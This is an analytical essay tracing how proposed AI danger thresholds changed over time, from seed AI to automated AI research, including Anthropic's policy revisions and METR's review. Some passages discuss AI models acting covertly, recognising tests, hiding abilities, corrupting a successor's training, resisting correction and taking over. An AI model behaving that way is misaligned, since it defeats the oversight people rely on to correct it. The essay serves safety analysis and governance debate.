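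The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

Reasoning models spread during the period METR used as its baseline, which could make later progress look more unusual than it was. Suppose scores rose by 1 point a month in the first half of that period and 2.5 in the second, for an average of 1.75. If progress then continued at 2.5 points a month, it would appear to have sped up by about 1.4 times, although the pace had not changed since the middle of the baseline. Epoch AI also found a one-off jump in scores when reasoning models arrived, which would raise the baseline average and partly cancel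 this effect. METR acknowledged that its baseline might have been unusually slow.

Epoch AI's tests can't show what happened after April, but they show that a new training method can produce a lasting acceleration without AI doing the research. This makes METR's undisclosed evidence about the cause especially important.

### Different judgements of the same threshold

By the middle of November, Anthropic, METR and Cotra had made several public judgements that seemed to conflict:

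| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet twofold | Models it had in July |
| November 2 | Anthropic, first amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold | Internal estimates and expected models |
| November 5 | METR | Crossing was plausible, and catastrophic risk was low | Models Anthropic had on July 15 |
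| November 6 | Cotra | Anthropic had already crossed it | Progress over the year to October |
| November 9 | Anthropic, assessment of Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though this was uncertain | One released model |
| November 10 | Anthropic, second amended prospectus | It had met the threshold | Expected models and the overall pace |

Anthropic was less certain in August than its public report suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below 2. It thought the true figure was more likely to be below this estimate than above it, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"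 would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than Anthropic believed it was.

Anthropic was more open about this in the November 2 filing. It said it was still evaluating its data and had not found that any current model passed the threshold, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a news item from the Chinese site DoNews (杨, 2026). It also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

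METR's judgement and Cotra's conflict less than they appear to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the threshold an early warning, so a model could pass it without being likely to cause a catastrophe. METR was also judging the models of mid-July, while Cotra was judging the pace of progress up to October. Anthropic's research could have doubled in speed while people still did the most important parts of it and the models remained too limited to cause a catastrophe. METR's reassurance does not extend to later models, including those on which Anthropic based its decision of November 10.

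Judging by observed progress alone, there is a stronger reason to doubt that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra compared the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much, and asked whether automation could plausibly explain the difference. The July policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI. METR's central estimates come very close to meeting the first test, but on the second they put progress at only about 1.7 times as fast. The estimates are uncertain enough that Anthropic might have passed both tests or neither.

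Whether further acceleration is likely also matters under the policy. METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent it, although Anthropic redacted the details. Given this evidence, Davidson now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. Faster research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, so a shortage of computing power does not rule out large gains. The shortage could still limit progress later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only by training at larger scales.

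METR's team had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and still did not fully agree on how much progress had accelerated. Anthropic may have passed its early warning threshold in the summer or autumn, or only come close to it, and the experts who studied the question most closely could not determine which. The company eventually declared that it had met the threshold because of models it had not yet built.

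## What caused each change of view

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research four times in the two years before it announced that it had met it. It may have been learning how to define something difficult, or moving a line that its models were about to cross. The same question arises about the larger changes, from seed AI to automated research, and there are at least five possible explanations. Each would leave different evidence:

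- If new evidence or arguments changed people's minds, these should have appeared before the change, and the people involved should mention them.
- If the cause was the move from hand-written code to large trained networks, the change should have followed that move, and the new milestone should suit trained networks better.
- If people wanted the milestone to do a new job, such as giving an early warning, they could have gone on believing in the old one.
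- If an institution needed something different, the new milestone should fit its decisions. A funder needs a broad term, an evaluator needs something testable, and a company needs a rule it can follow.
- If the cause was nearness, the change should have come when models were about to reach the milestone, and it should have made the consequences lighter or put them off.

More than one of these explanations can be true. The reasons people gave at the time are useful evidence, but people may have had other reasons, especially if they worked for a company that gained from the change.

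### From seed AI to decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom kept seed AI in his takeover story and added the question of how far ahead a single project would get. Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on that question in 2008, and by 2013 Yudkowsky took more seriously the possibility that no single project would get far ahead. The order of events suggests that the argument came before the change of view.

The other explanations fit badly. Large trained networks had begun to win image-recognition contests in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence* came out, but a lead over rivals matters just as much if programmers write the AI by hand, so the networks' success does not explain the change. The purpose of the milestone had not changed either, since both milestones marked a point of no return. No AI in 2014 was close to reaching either of them.

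Yudkowsky hardly changed his view. On the web page where he calls his early work obsolete, he still argues that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future. The new milestone became prominent because other people joined the debate, many of them through Bostrom's book, and a widely read book can spread an idea whether or not its argument is the best one. Bostrom's reasons for using the concept are fairly clear, but it is much less clear why his readers adopted it.

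### From decisive strategic advantage to transformative AI

For each cause that Open Philanthropy might fund, Karnofsky asked how large the effects could be in the most extreme case, even if that case was unlikely. For American policy, he and his colleagues had discussed changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought AI's effects might be larger still, so he compared them with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A funder can make that comparison without knowing whether one project would dominate the rest. Karnofsky was therefore using the milestone to measure the stakes, whereas it had previously been used to mark a point of no return.

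Progress in AI helps explain why Karnofsky introduced a new term in 2016. He noted that several large AI laboratories had started since 2010, including OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion, and he worried that forecasters were not allowing for this growth. This growth was a reason to take AI seriously, but he could have used an existing term, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. A survey had already asked leading researchers when it would arrive, and the median estimate was a 10% chance by 2024. Karnofsky instead chose a term that would also cover AI with only a few very strong abilities.

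The best-known arguments for a gradual takeoff came too late to explain the original choice of term. Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018 and *What failure looks like* in 2019, although he had made some of the same points in discussions of Bostrom's book in 2014. His essays probably helped the term last and change from a measure of the stakes into a stand-in for danger. Karnofsky seems to have chosen the term to suit a funder's needs. This is fairly certain because he gave his reasons in the post that introduced it.

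### From transformative AI to autonomous replication

Barnes thought that using a dangerous model inside a company could be almost as risky as releasing it, so her team needed an early warning that it could test. The new job is hard to separate from the institution's needs here, because evaluators exist to give warnings.

The way developers build AI also mattered more in this change than in the earlier ones. Programmers who write an AI by hand know roughly what they have put into it, but a trained network may have abilities its developers never planned. Users sometimes discover these months after release, so somebody has to test for them. Barnes said most of her team's work went into finding out everything a model could do.

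Replication also drew attention partly because models were getting close to it. In June 2023 Barnes said that models could already do many of the basic steps involved in making money, gaining resources and copying themselves, which made replication worth testing. No company had yet published a policy that tied safeguards to replication, so no company could have changed its view to escape such a commitment.

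Later recollections mostly agree with this account. According to one second-hand report from 2024, Christiano regretted how much people had come to treat replication as a danger in its own right, when it had begun mainly as an easily measured, rough proxy for other dangers. In 2026 one of METR's leaders wrote, in a comment on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the organisation's broad aims had hardly changed. It wanted to stop an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, and to give independent advice. But the commenter acknowledged that this memory might be unreliable, and that METR might once have put more emphasis on getting companies to promise safeguards in advance.

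### From replication to automated research

This change is the hardest to explain. Anthropic said that the level of replication it had first chosen did not call for stronger safeguards, and that automated research might outpace the company's ability to deal with new risks. There was little new evidence for either argument in October 2024. Models were still failing replication tests that year, and nobody had shown that AI could take over AI research.

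*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argued from recent progress in AI agents that autonomous AI research could soon be possible. It recommended that companies monitor their own systems for agents that start training runs without permission. The paper appeared six months after Anthropic's change, so it can help explain why the milestone spread but not why Anthropic adopted it.

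By the middle of 2024, critics of the replication milestone argued that an escaped AI would have to hide from people while keeping up with laboratories with far more computers. They added that companies would meanwhile be deliberately giving millions of other AI systems sensitive work, including AI research. This argument may have influenced Anthropic, since the timing fits and it leads to the milestone Anthropic chose, but Anthropic's explanation does not mention it.

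Anthropic may also have dropped the replication trigger because models were getting close to it. METR's estimates put a leading model within the trigger's range of task lengths by November 2025. If Anthropic had kept the trigger, it would probably have been arguing within a year or so about whether a model had met it. Keeping the trigger might have added few requirements, because it called for the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic switched on in May 2025 because of the risk from weapons. But Anthropic could not have been sure of that in October 2024.

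A new judgement about which danger mattered more seems to explain this change best, but this explanation is much less certain than those for the previous two changes. The table shows how well each explanation fits.

| Change | New evidence or argument | How AI is built | New job | Institutional need | Nearness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI to decisive strategic advantage | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Moderate |
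| Decisive strategic advantage to transformative AI | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Weak | Fairly high |
| Transformative AI to autonomous replication | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | High |
| Autonomous replication to automated research | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some | Possible | Fairly low |

### The case that Anthropic moved its thresholds for convenience

Nobody had much to gain by moving a threshold until companies had made promises about it that would be expensive to keep. Since then, Anthropic's revisions have often suited the company. In October 2024 it turned a trigger into a checkpoint, in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and in July 2026 it made the test for automated research harder to meet. If a company were only correcting mistakes, it should sometimes find that a rule had been too weak.

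SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, criticised the October 2024 policy for replacing precise thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions. In its next round of ratings, it lowered Anthropic's score to 35%, which was still the highest of any company, and classed that score as weak. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that employees would now design tests as they went along. Another critic argued that Anthropic had already begun to treat its replication threshold as only a warning line in a May 2024 report, months before it changed the policy. The critic thought the threshold might well have been too low, but said Anthropic should have raised it openly first.

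The best evidence for this case comes from Karnofsky, who defends the changes. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the 2026 policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing AI R&D-5, or a similar threshold for weapons, within two years. He thought Anthropic could not put the required protection against states in place by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or otherwise slowing it just as much. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

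Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, the level below, two weeks after saying it was getting harder to rule out. Critics also felt that the company had broken its word. One wrote in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another pointed out that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive both had large financial interests in the company.

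### The case that it learned from experience

In 2023 Karnofsky imagined a single risk threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid causing serious danger, but late enough that they could persuade governments to act. Experience with assessing the risk from biological and chemical weapons changed his mind. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this the "grey zone" and thought a company that paused alone while in it would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

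This episode also counts against the convenience case, because Anthropic accepted extra work and annoyed some customers without proof of danger. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked there because the goal was ambitious but achievable. Protecting a model against people tricking it into giving weapons advice required cooperation across the company, and the policy gave busy employees a reason to help. The next safeguards were so daunting that the urgency disappeared.

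Anthropic found that its original schedule of testing every three months took time that teams could have spent improving the tests. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between a model's abilities and the next threshold because nobody knew how large the margin should be.

The move away from unilateral pauses also had precedents. METR's original proposal in 2023 included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. In October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without matching them. Karnofsky says he never wanted careful companies to slow down while others did not, and that he had expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. His critics answer that for many people the whole point of these policies was the promise to stop under certain conditions, and that some had made career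 decisions because of it. One participant who had disagreed with a leading critic of these policies conceded that the critic's view had held up better.

Both explanations can be partly right, since a company is likely to notice the faults of a burdensome rule sooner than those of one that is easy to follow. Learning seems the better explanation for the October 2024 change, but the nearness of the milestone clearly mattered in February 2026. Anthropic changed the consequences of reaching it before having to face them. Its policy said that a situation in which competitors moved ahead while a careful developer paused had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

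Karnofsky predicted that companies would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer required them to stop. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold fits this prediction, but its public report in August, which METR thought understated the acceleration, fits it less well.

### Is this Good's loop again?

Perhaps the view never really changed, and "automated research" is just a new name for the intelligence explosion. The central argument is the same, and so is the main uncertainty, which is whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Eth and Davidson's *r* is an attempt to measure what Yudkowsky called the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

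A seed AI would improve by rewriting its own code, whereas a company trains new networks using chips, data, human researchers and many copies of earlier models. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement now refers to. The most natural answer is the whole research operation, including the people.

Whether an AI's goals would last depends partly on how it improves itself. Yudkowsky argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. A mind that could modify itself precisely would tend to protect its goals for the same reason. But an AI that trains a successor may not be able to choose the successor's goals precisely, because it might have to rely on the same imperfect training methods as human developers. Neither good nor bad goals would then be sure to survive from one generation to the next.

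A company also has more ways to interrupt the process, since people control the budget and the chips. The process may also work badly without people. Salvaggio argues that AI agents with the same training tend to settle on the same ideas. In a 2026 experiment that Salvaggio describes, researchers gave agents the questions from unpublished conference papers and had human researchers grade the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they ignored feedback and carried on with approaches that had obviously failed.

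This is good evidence that those agents could not have run a laboratory by themselves. It is much weaker evidence against faster progress, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while people still had to help with the most important parts of the research.

The new milestone differs most from the old ones in whether humans are still needed. Good and Yudkowsky both set the milestone at a point where the AI no longer needed human help, but a company can meet Anthropic's threshold while human researchers are still essential. AI's share of the work may rise gradually, without a noticeable start to the self-improvement loop.

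Recursive self-improvement did return in a new form, but the view had changed in the meantime. For several years, many people worried about dangers that did not depend on Good's argument. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI included surveillance and autonomous weapons, which could transform society without any AI improving another. AIs that copied themselves could also commit crimes on a huge scale without becoming more intelligent.

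### Where the five stages are too tidy

The sequence is a rough guide to what people emphasised, but the periods of emphasis overlapped. In August 2024, METR compared the first three company frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and listed both replication and automated research among the dangers they covered. That was two months before Anthropic supposedly moved from replication to automated research. Anthropic then used a single checkpoint as an early sign of both.

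The idea of automated research as a milestone also predates 2024. AI that could do the work of human scientists was the first item in Karnofsky's detailed 2016 definition. There were also alternatives to seed AI in its own time. Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence explosion from two other schools of thought about the future of machine intelligence, one of which emphasised steadily accelerating technological change.

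Not every company reached the last stage. In December 2025, METR found that the policies of Meta and the Emirati company G42 covered neither replication nor automated research. Meta's policy addressed cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and G42's addressed cyberattacks and biological threats. xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver listed loss of control as a general category. A history based on Anthropic's policies, which are unusually detailed and come with published explanations, can easily make one company's decisions look like the opinion of the whole field.

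Some of the stages also involve the same few people. Karnofsky was a funder when he defined transformative AI in 2016. He helped METR develop the idea of company safety policies in 2023, and then went to work on Anthropic's policy. Dario Amodei, one of the three friends whose advice Karnofsky relied on in 2016, became Anthropic's chief executive. Their views may have changed, but their jobs did too, and choosing grants requires a different milestone from deciding whether to train the next model.

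## How much confidence any proposed danger point deserves

People have changed their usual answer four times in about 25 years, but this doesn't show that the present one is probably wrong unless the earlier answers turned out to be wrong. People can also give up a milestone because they need one for a different purpose, or stop talking about it while it is still as plausible as ever.

### What happened to each milestone

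The only way to refute a proposed danger point is to reach it and find that the danger has not begun. Most of the milestones have not been reached, so nobody has been able to test them.

| Milestone | What happened to it | Did a prediction fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | People replaced it without a test, then made its feedback loop more precise as automated research | Only about who would build it |
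| Decisive strategic advantage | People replaced it without a test | No, since no AI project has had such a lead |
| Transformative AI | Not reached; Karnofsky made it more precise as PASTA | Some forecasts of its date |
| Autonomous replication | Partly reached, under easy laboratory conditions | Perhaps, about how early the warning should come |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met its own threshold, going by the models it expected to build; full automation is still ahead | Too early to tell |

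Many critics have objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts their objections into doubts about the assumed growth, bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power, limits on how far a system can improve itself, and complaints about how people argue for the risk. These objections suggest an explosion is less likely, or would be slower. But nobody has built a program that passed Yudkowsky's threshold and then stalled, so the idea is contested rather than refuted.

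Some forecasts made alongside the milestones failed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano faults Yudkowsky for expecting real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The Bio Anchors report's central date for transformative AI also no longer looks plausible. But a forecast can be wrong about who will build a dangerous system, or when, and still be right about what would make it dangerous.

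Of the proposed danger points, replication comes closest to a failed prediction. By late 2025 models had roughly reached the level of replication ability at which Anthropic had planned in 2023 to add safeguards, and they have not spread out of control. But that level was an early warning, so any mistake was about how much warning people needed. The same is true of automated research, where METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold while posing little risk of catastrophe.

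So at most one of the four changes corrected a failed prediction about danger, and even that one is doubtful.

### The argument from past revision

The philosopher Larry Laudan made an argument of this kind about science. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) lists theories that worked well in their time and that scientists later rejected, such as phlogiston in chemistry, the caloric theory of heat, and the ether that physicists thought carried light waves. If those theories could succeed and still be false, the success of today's theories does not show that they are true. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

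To put a number on the same argument about AI, one can use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose somebody has no idea how often a thing happens and treats every rate, from never to always, as equally likely. If it then happens *s* times out of *n*, the probability that it will happen next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With four replacements out of four, this gives 5/6, or about 83%, that people will replace the present view too.

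This number is much weaker than it looks. Four cases are very few, and they are not independent, because Yudkowsky, Christiano and Karnofsky had been reading and answering each other for years. Nor does anything in the history determine how to count them:

| What one counts | Result | Laplace's rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of the leading milestone | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| The same, plus Anthropic's four revisions of its research threshold | 8 of 8 | 90% |
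| Changes that corrected a failed prediction about danger | 1 of 4, at most | 33% |
| Years since 2000 in which the leading milestone changed | 4 of about 25 | 19% for the next year |

The "four out of four" count is also flawed because its result was guaranteed. Once there had been five views, the first four must all have been replaced. Counting by years avoids this problem, since the view could have changed in any year and in most years did not, but this method estimates how likely the view is to change next year, not whether the present view is right.

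The proposed milestones also have a weaker record than Laudan's theories. Chemists used phlogiston to explain real experiments, but nobody has yet predicted a catastrophe from a proposed danger point and seen it happen. That would be a reason for modest confidence in automated research as the danger point even if nobody had ever proposed a different one.

A more hopeful reading of the same history is that people have been getting closer to the truth. Some philosophers answer Laudan in a similar way. Physicists gave up the ether, but they kept the equations for reflected light that Augustin Fresnel had worked out while believing in it. In the AI debate, people have kept Good's feedback loop, which reappears in PASTA and the companies' thresholds.

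The best evidence for convergence is that someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument and someone who accepts Christiano's would both want to watch the same laboratories, although they would expect to see different things there. In 2022 Christiano denied that being smart enough to improve itself was "a crucial threshold" for an AI. He expected AI to get gradually better at improving AI, mostly by doing research the way people do. Companies now measure something very similar.

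Replication fits this story badly, since copies of an AI can multiply without getting smarter. People may also have settled on automated research because AI companies are doing it now and evaluators can study it, but those reasons wouldn't make it the right answer. They agree much less about what comes after it. In Conitzer's working group, the proposed conditions for starting recursive self-improvement ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. One person had declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list of conditions. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because the members were imagining different outcomes.

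Past revisions therefore give fair reason to expect more, but they are only weak evidence that people are watching the wrong process. People may be right about the process and still have little idea at what point in it the danger begins.

### What survival so far can show

AI has passed several proposed milestones, at least in part, without a catastrophe. This suggests that the danger lies further ahead, but only to the extent that someone would have noticed if it had already begun.

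Suppose, for illustration, that somebody starts with a 0.5 probability that the danger point lies at a milestone AI has already passed, 0.3 that it lies at the full automation of AI research, and 0.2 that it lies at a decisive strategic advantage. They would then update each probability by multiplying it by the chance of seeing no harm so far if that answer were correct, and scale the results to add up to 1.

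If the danger point is one of the two milestones still ahead, the chance of having seen no harm so far is 1. If it is a milestone already passed, that chance depends on how likely it is that harm would have appeared by now. If harm was certain to have appeared, the passed milestone's probability falls from 0.5 to 0, and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If harm had only a 50% chance of appearing, the 0.5 falls to 0.25 before rescaling. The three values, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, then add up to 0.75, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

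| Chance that crossing would have shown itself by now | Already passed | Full research automation | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 11% | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In every row, full research automation remains one and a half times as likely as a decisive advantage to be the dangerous milestone, because surviving so far is not evidence for one future milestone over another.

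The 11% row applies if the danger point is where catastrophe becomes possible rather than immediate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models catastrophe the way economists model environmental disasters, as a hazard, meaning a risk that builds up over time. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. If AI had reached that level of danger a year ago, there would still have been an 89% chance of no catastrophe since then, so a quiet year should lower the first probability only from 0.50 to 0.47.

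The paper separates two sources of this hazard. A model of a given ability adds risk every month it exists, and training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk with each gain in ability. A company that stopped just after a milestone would avoid the risk of training stronger models but still face the monthly risk from the models it already had.

Harm can also begin well before it shows. A discussion of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) gives the example of the space probe Mars Observer, in which vapour built up for 11 months and no sensor registered a problem until it was too late. An engineer checking after ten months would have seen only reassuring data. An AI that had corrupted its successor's training might leave similarly reassuring data.

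AI companies do rely on past experience in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably have no severe hidden misalignment, partly because its earlier models seem not to have had any. The report also lists ways this argument could fail. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, they might recognise tests more often, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. The first two would make it less likely that a past crossing had been noticed, and the third would make earlier models a poor guide to new ones.

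Conitzer illustrates that last problem with a story. Two neighbours share a house that may be made of extremely flammable materials. For years both have lit tiny candles without burning it down. Then the shops start selling only large candles that give off much more heat. The neighbours are so used to candles that they carry on lighting them, although their experience shows only that the house can withstand small flames.

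### Is there only one critical try?

Yudkowsky has long argued that humanity gets one try at aligning a sufficiently powerful AI, meaning giving it goals that are safe for people. *AGI Ruin* (2022) calls this the "first critical try". He thought people might well solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, and compared this to progress in neural networks. For decades, most networks passed signals between layers using a complicated function called a sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, worked better. Yudkowsky expected the first critical try to come before people had made similar improvements to their alignment methods.

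He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. They divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. Before, an AI cannot kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. After, it could do so if it tried, so it must never try. People can run as many experiments as they like Before, but what they learn has to work After, in conditions they could not test.

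The supplement, quoted at length in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to making a co-worker the dictator of a country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up or take the job away, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army. Researchers might try to read an AI's mind, or fool it into thinking it had a chance to take over. They would be relying on a theory of how its mind works, and that theory would get its first real test only when the AI could actually take over.

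None of this requires anyone to know when Before ends. The review says the book compares AI development to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes. Nobody can see which rung that is, but reaching it still kills everyone. Smooth improvement in AI wouldn't help, because a slow climb ends at the same rung.

The top rung is in effect a decisive strategic advantage, so a milestone that companies no longer use still supports one of the main arguments for danger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the connection explicit in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), which defines the critical try as the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they chose to. Carlsmith writes that a single AI might be able to do this alone, a group might be able to do it by working together, or many AI systems might do it without cooperating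 if they grabbed power at about the same time.

Each would put the critical try at a different moment. Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let a single AI reach that position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But if they rely on other powerful AI systems to guard against it, all the systems together might be able to take over. Carlsmith also warns that people won't necessarily know when a critical try is happening, and that getting one right may only lead to another with a more powerful AI.

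In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the critical try. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this point with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can study small-scale alignment failures and set standards they don't yet meet for understanding how a model works. Christiano also doubts that a powerful AI would have spent years hiding what it could do. Developers train AI to produce impressive results, and that training would tend to weed out a system that held back.

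He conceded, though, that there might be no "fire alarm" before AI became catastrophically dangerous, and that a takeover could be abrupt. He also thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to learn the available lessons. In his view, this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied that people can learn something from weaker systems, and that what matters is whether they can learn enough. *AGI Ruin* itself accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from such systems. The defenders seem to be right on this narrow point, which leaves a disagreement about how much of what people learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. Both sides think the lessons carry over to some extent, but neither has measured how far.

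In the discussion of the review, an alignment researcher gave a reason to expect them to carry over fairly well. The researcher predicted that there will be many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last and with a bigger job, from intern to manager to mayor. Disaster could come without warning only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected failures of growing size along the way, and thought that if catastrophe still followed, people would have had many chances to prevent it and failed each time.

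This makes it seem unlikely that disaster would approach without any warning, but it is less convincing about the last step. Each time developers catch a Bob misbehaving, they change the training until the misbehaviour stops, which may remove the bad intention or only its visible signs. Another participant pointed out that monitoring isn't fully tested until an AI really can take over, and nobody can repeat that test after a failure. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, which proposes focusing on catching and correcting misaligned models in early general AI systems, has the same limit. Its plan is sensible as long as a misaligned model cannot prevent the correction.

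Christiano was also hopeful because he expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. Anthropic may have reached about that point in 2026, but METR's estimate covers what the models can do, not whether alignment research sped up. One participant in the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* worried that it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people. If so, the period in which AI helps most with alignment could be very short.

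Critics also complain that no evidence could count against a danger nobody can date, as the company Mechanize does in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The complaint is partly fair, since someone who expects catastrophe at some level of capability can respond to each level that proves safe by saying the danger lies at a higher one. But researchers can test other parts of the dispute, such as whether safety methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next, and whether misbehaviour becomes easier or harder to catch. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave open: what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually win.

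If we don't know which generation of AI will be the first to pose catastrophic danger, we should be less confident both that it is the next one and that it is several generations away. Suppose it is equally likely to be any of the next ten. Then a prediction that it is the next one has a 90% chance of being wrong, and a prediction that the next five will be safe has only a 50% chance of being right. If those five do prove safe, the chance that the sixth is the dangerous one rises from 10% to 20%, because only five possibilities remain.

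Stopping too early means losing the benefits of a safe system, perhaps for years, but going one step too far can't be undone. A 10% chance of catastrophe would be far too high for almost any other product. So someone who doubts that the next system will be the dangerous one can still have a strong reason not to build it yet.

### Setting thresholds without knowing where the danger is

A threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary. Speed limits are useful although nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour. Conitzer makes a similar point about recursive self-improvement, which may not begin with any single decision, though people could make starting it a distinct decision by defining a clear red line. But anyone can start a so-called self-improvement process that goes nowhere, so a red line that applied to everything with that name would include harmless projects.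 Jackson discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from actual recursive self-improvement in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology.

If nobody knows where the danger begins, any proposed danger point needs a wide safety margin, and faster progress requires a wider one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task models can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose the danger might begin when models can do 60-hour tasks, and a company needs six months to prepare new safeguards. Task length would grow about 3.2-fold in that time, so the company would have to start preparing when models can do 19-hour tasks. If its tests might also underestimate a model by half, it should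 start when they show between nine and ten hours. If the danger might also begin at 30 hours instead of 60, it should start when they show about five.

Public models can already do tasks of up to 27 hours, so every one of those alarms would have gone off by now. With a margin that wide, a company would spend money on safeguards and hold back useful models, quite possibly for no reason, and after several false alarms its staff would take the next one less seriously. Anthropic dropped its own fixed margin because nobody knew how wide to make it. A narrow margin leaves little room for measurement error. Anthropic found this in August, when one of its indicators stood at 1.97 against a threshold of 2, and an error of 2% would have changed the answer.

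A single bad measurement matters less when there are several indicators. Kinniment and colleagues also found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes using several indicators more important now. Suppose a company has five independent indicators, each of which detects real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time.

| The company acts when | Chance of detecting real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
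|---|---|---|
| Any indicator goes off | Over 99% | 41% |
| At least three go off | 94% | 1% |
| All five go off | 33% | Almost none |

Acting on three out of five indicators looks much better than relying on any one, but the calculation assumes that they fail separately. That is unlikely if all five test the same model's behaviour, because a model that could recognise tests might pass every one. The company would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results, how much of its work it has handed to AI, and what its systems can access.

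Regulators have often used computing power instead, because it is easy to count. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, while a 2023 American executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher. Neither threshold accounts for better algorithms. The paper also cites a proposal for a safe operating limit that would cover an AI's behaviour and social effects as well as its capability.

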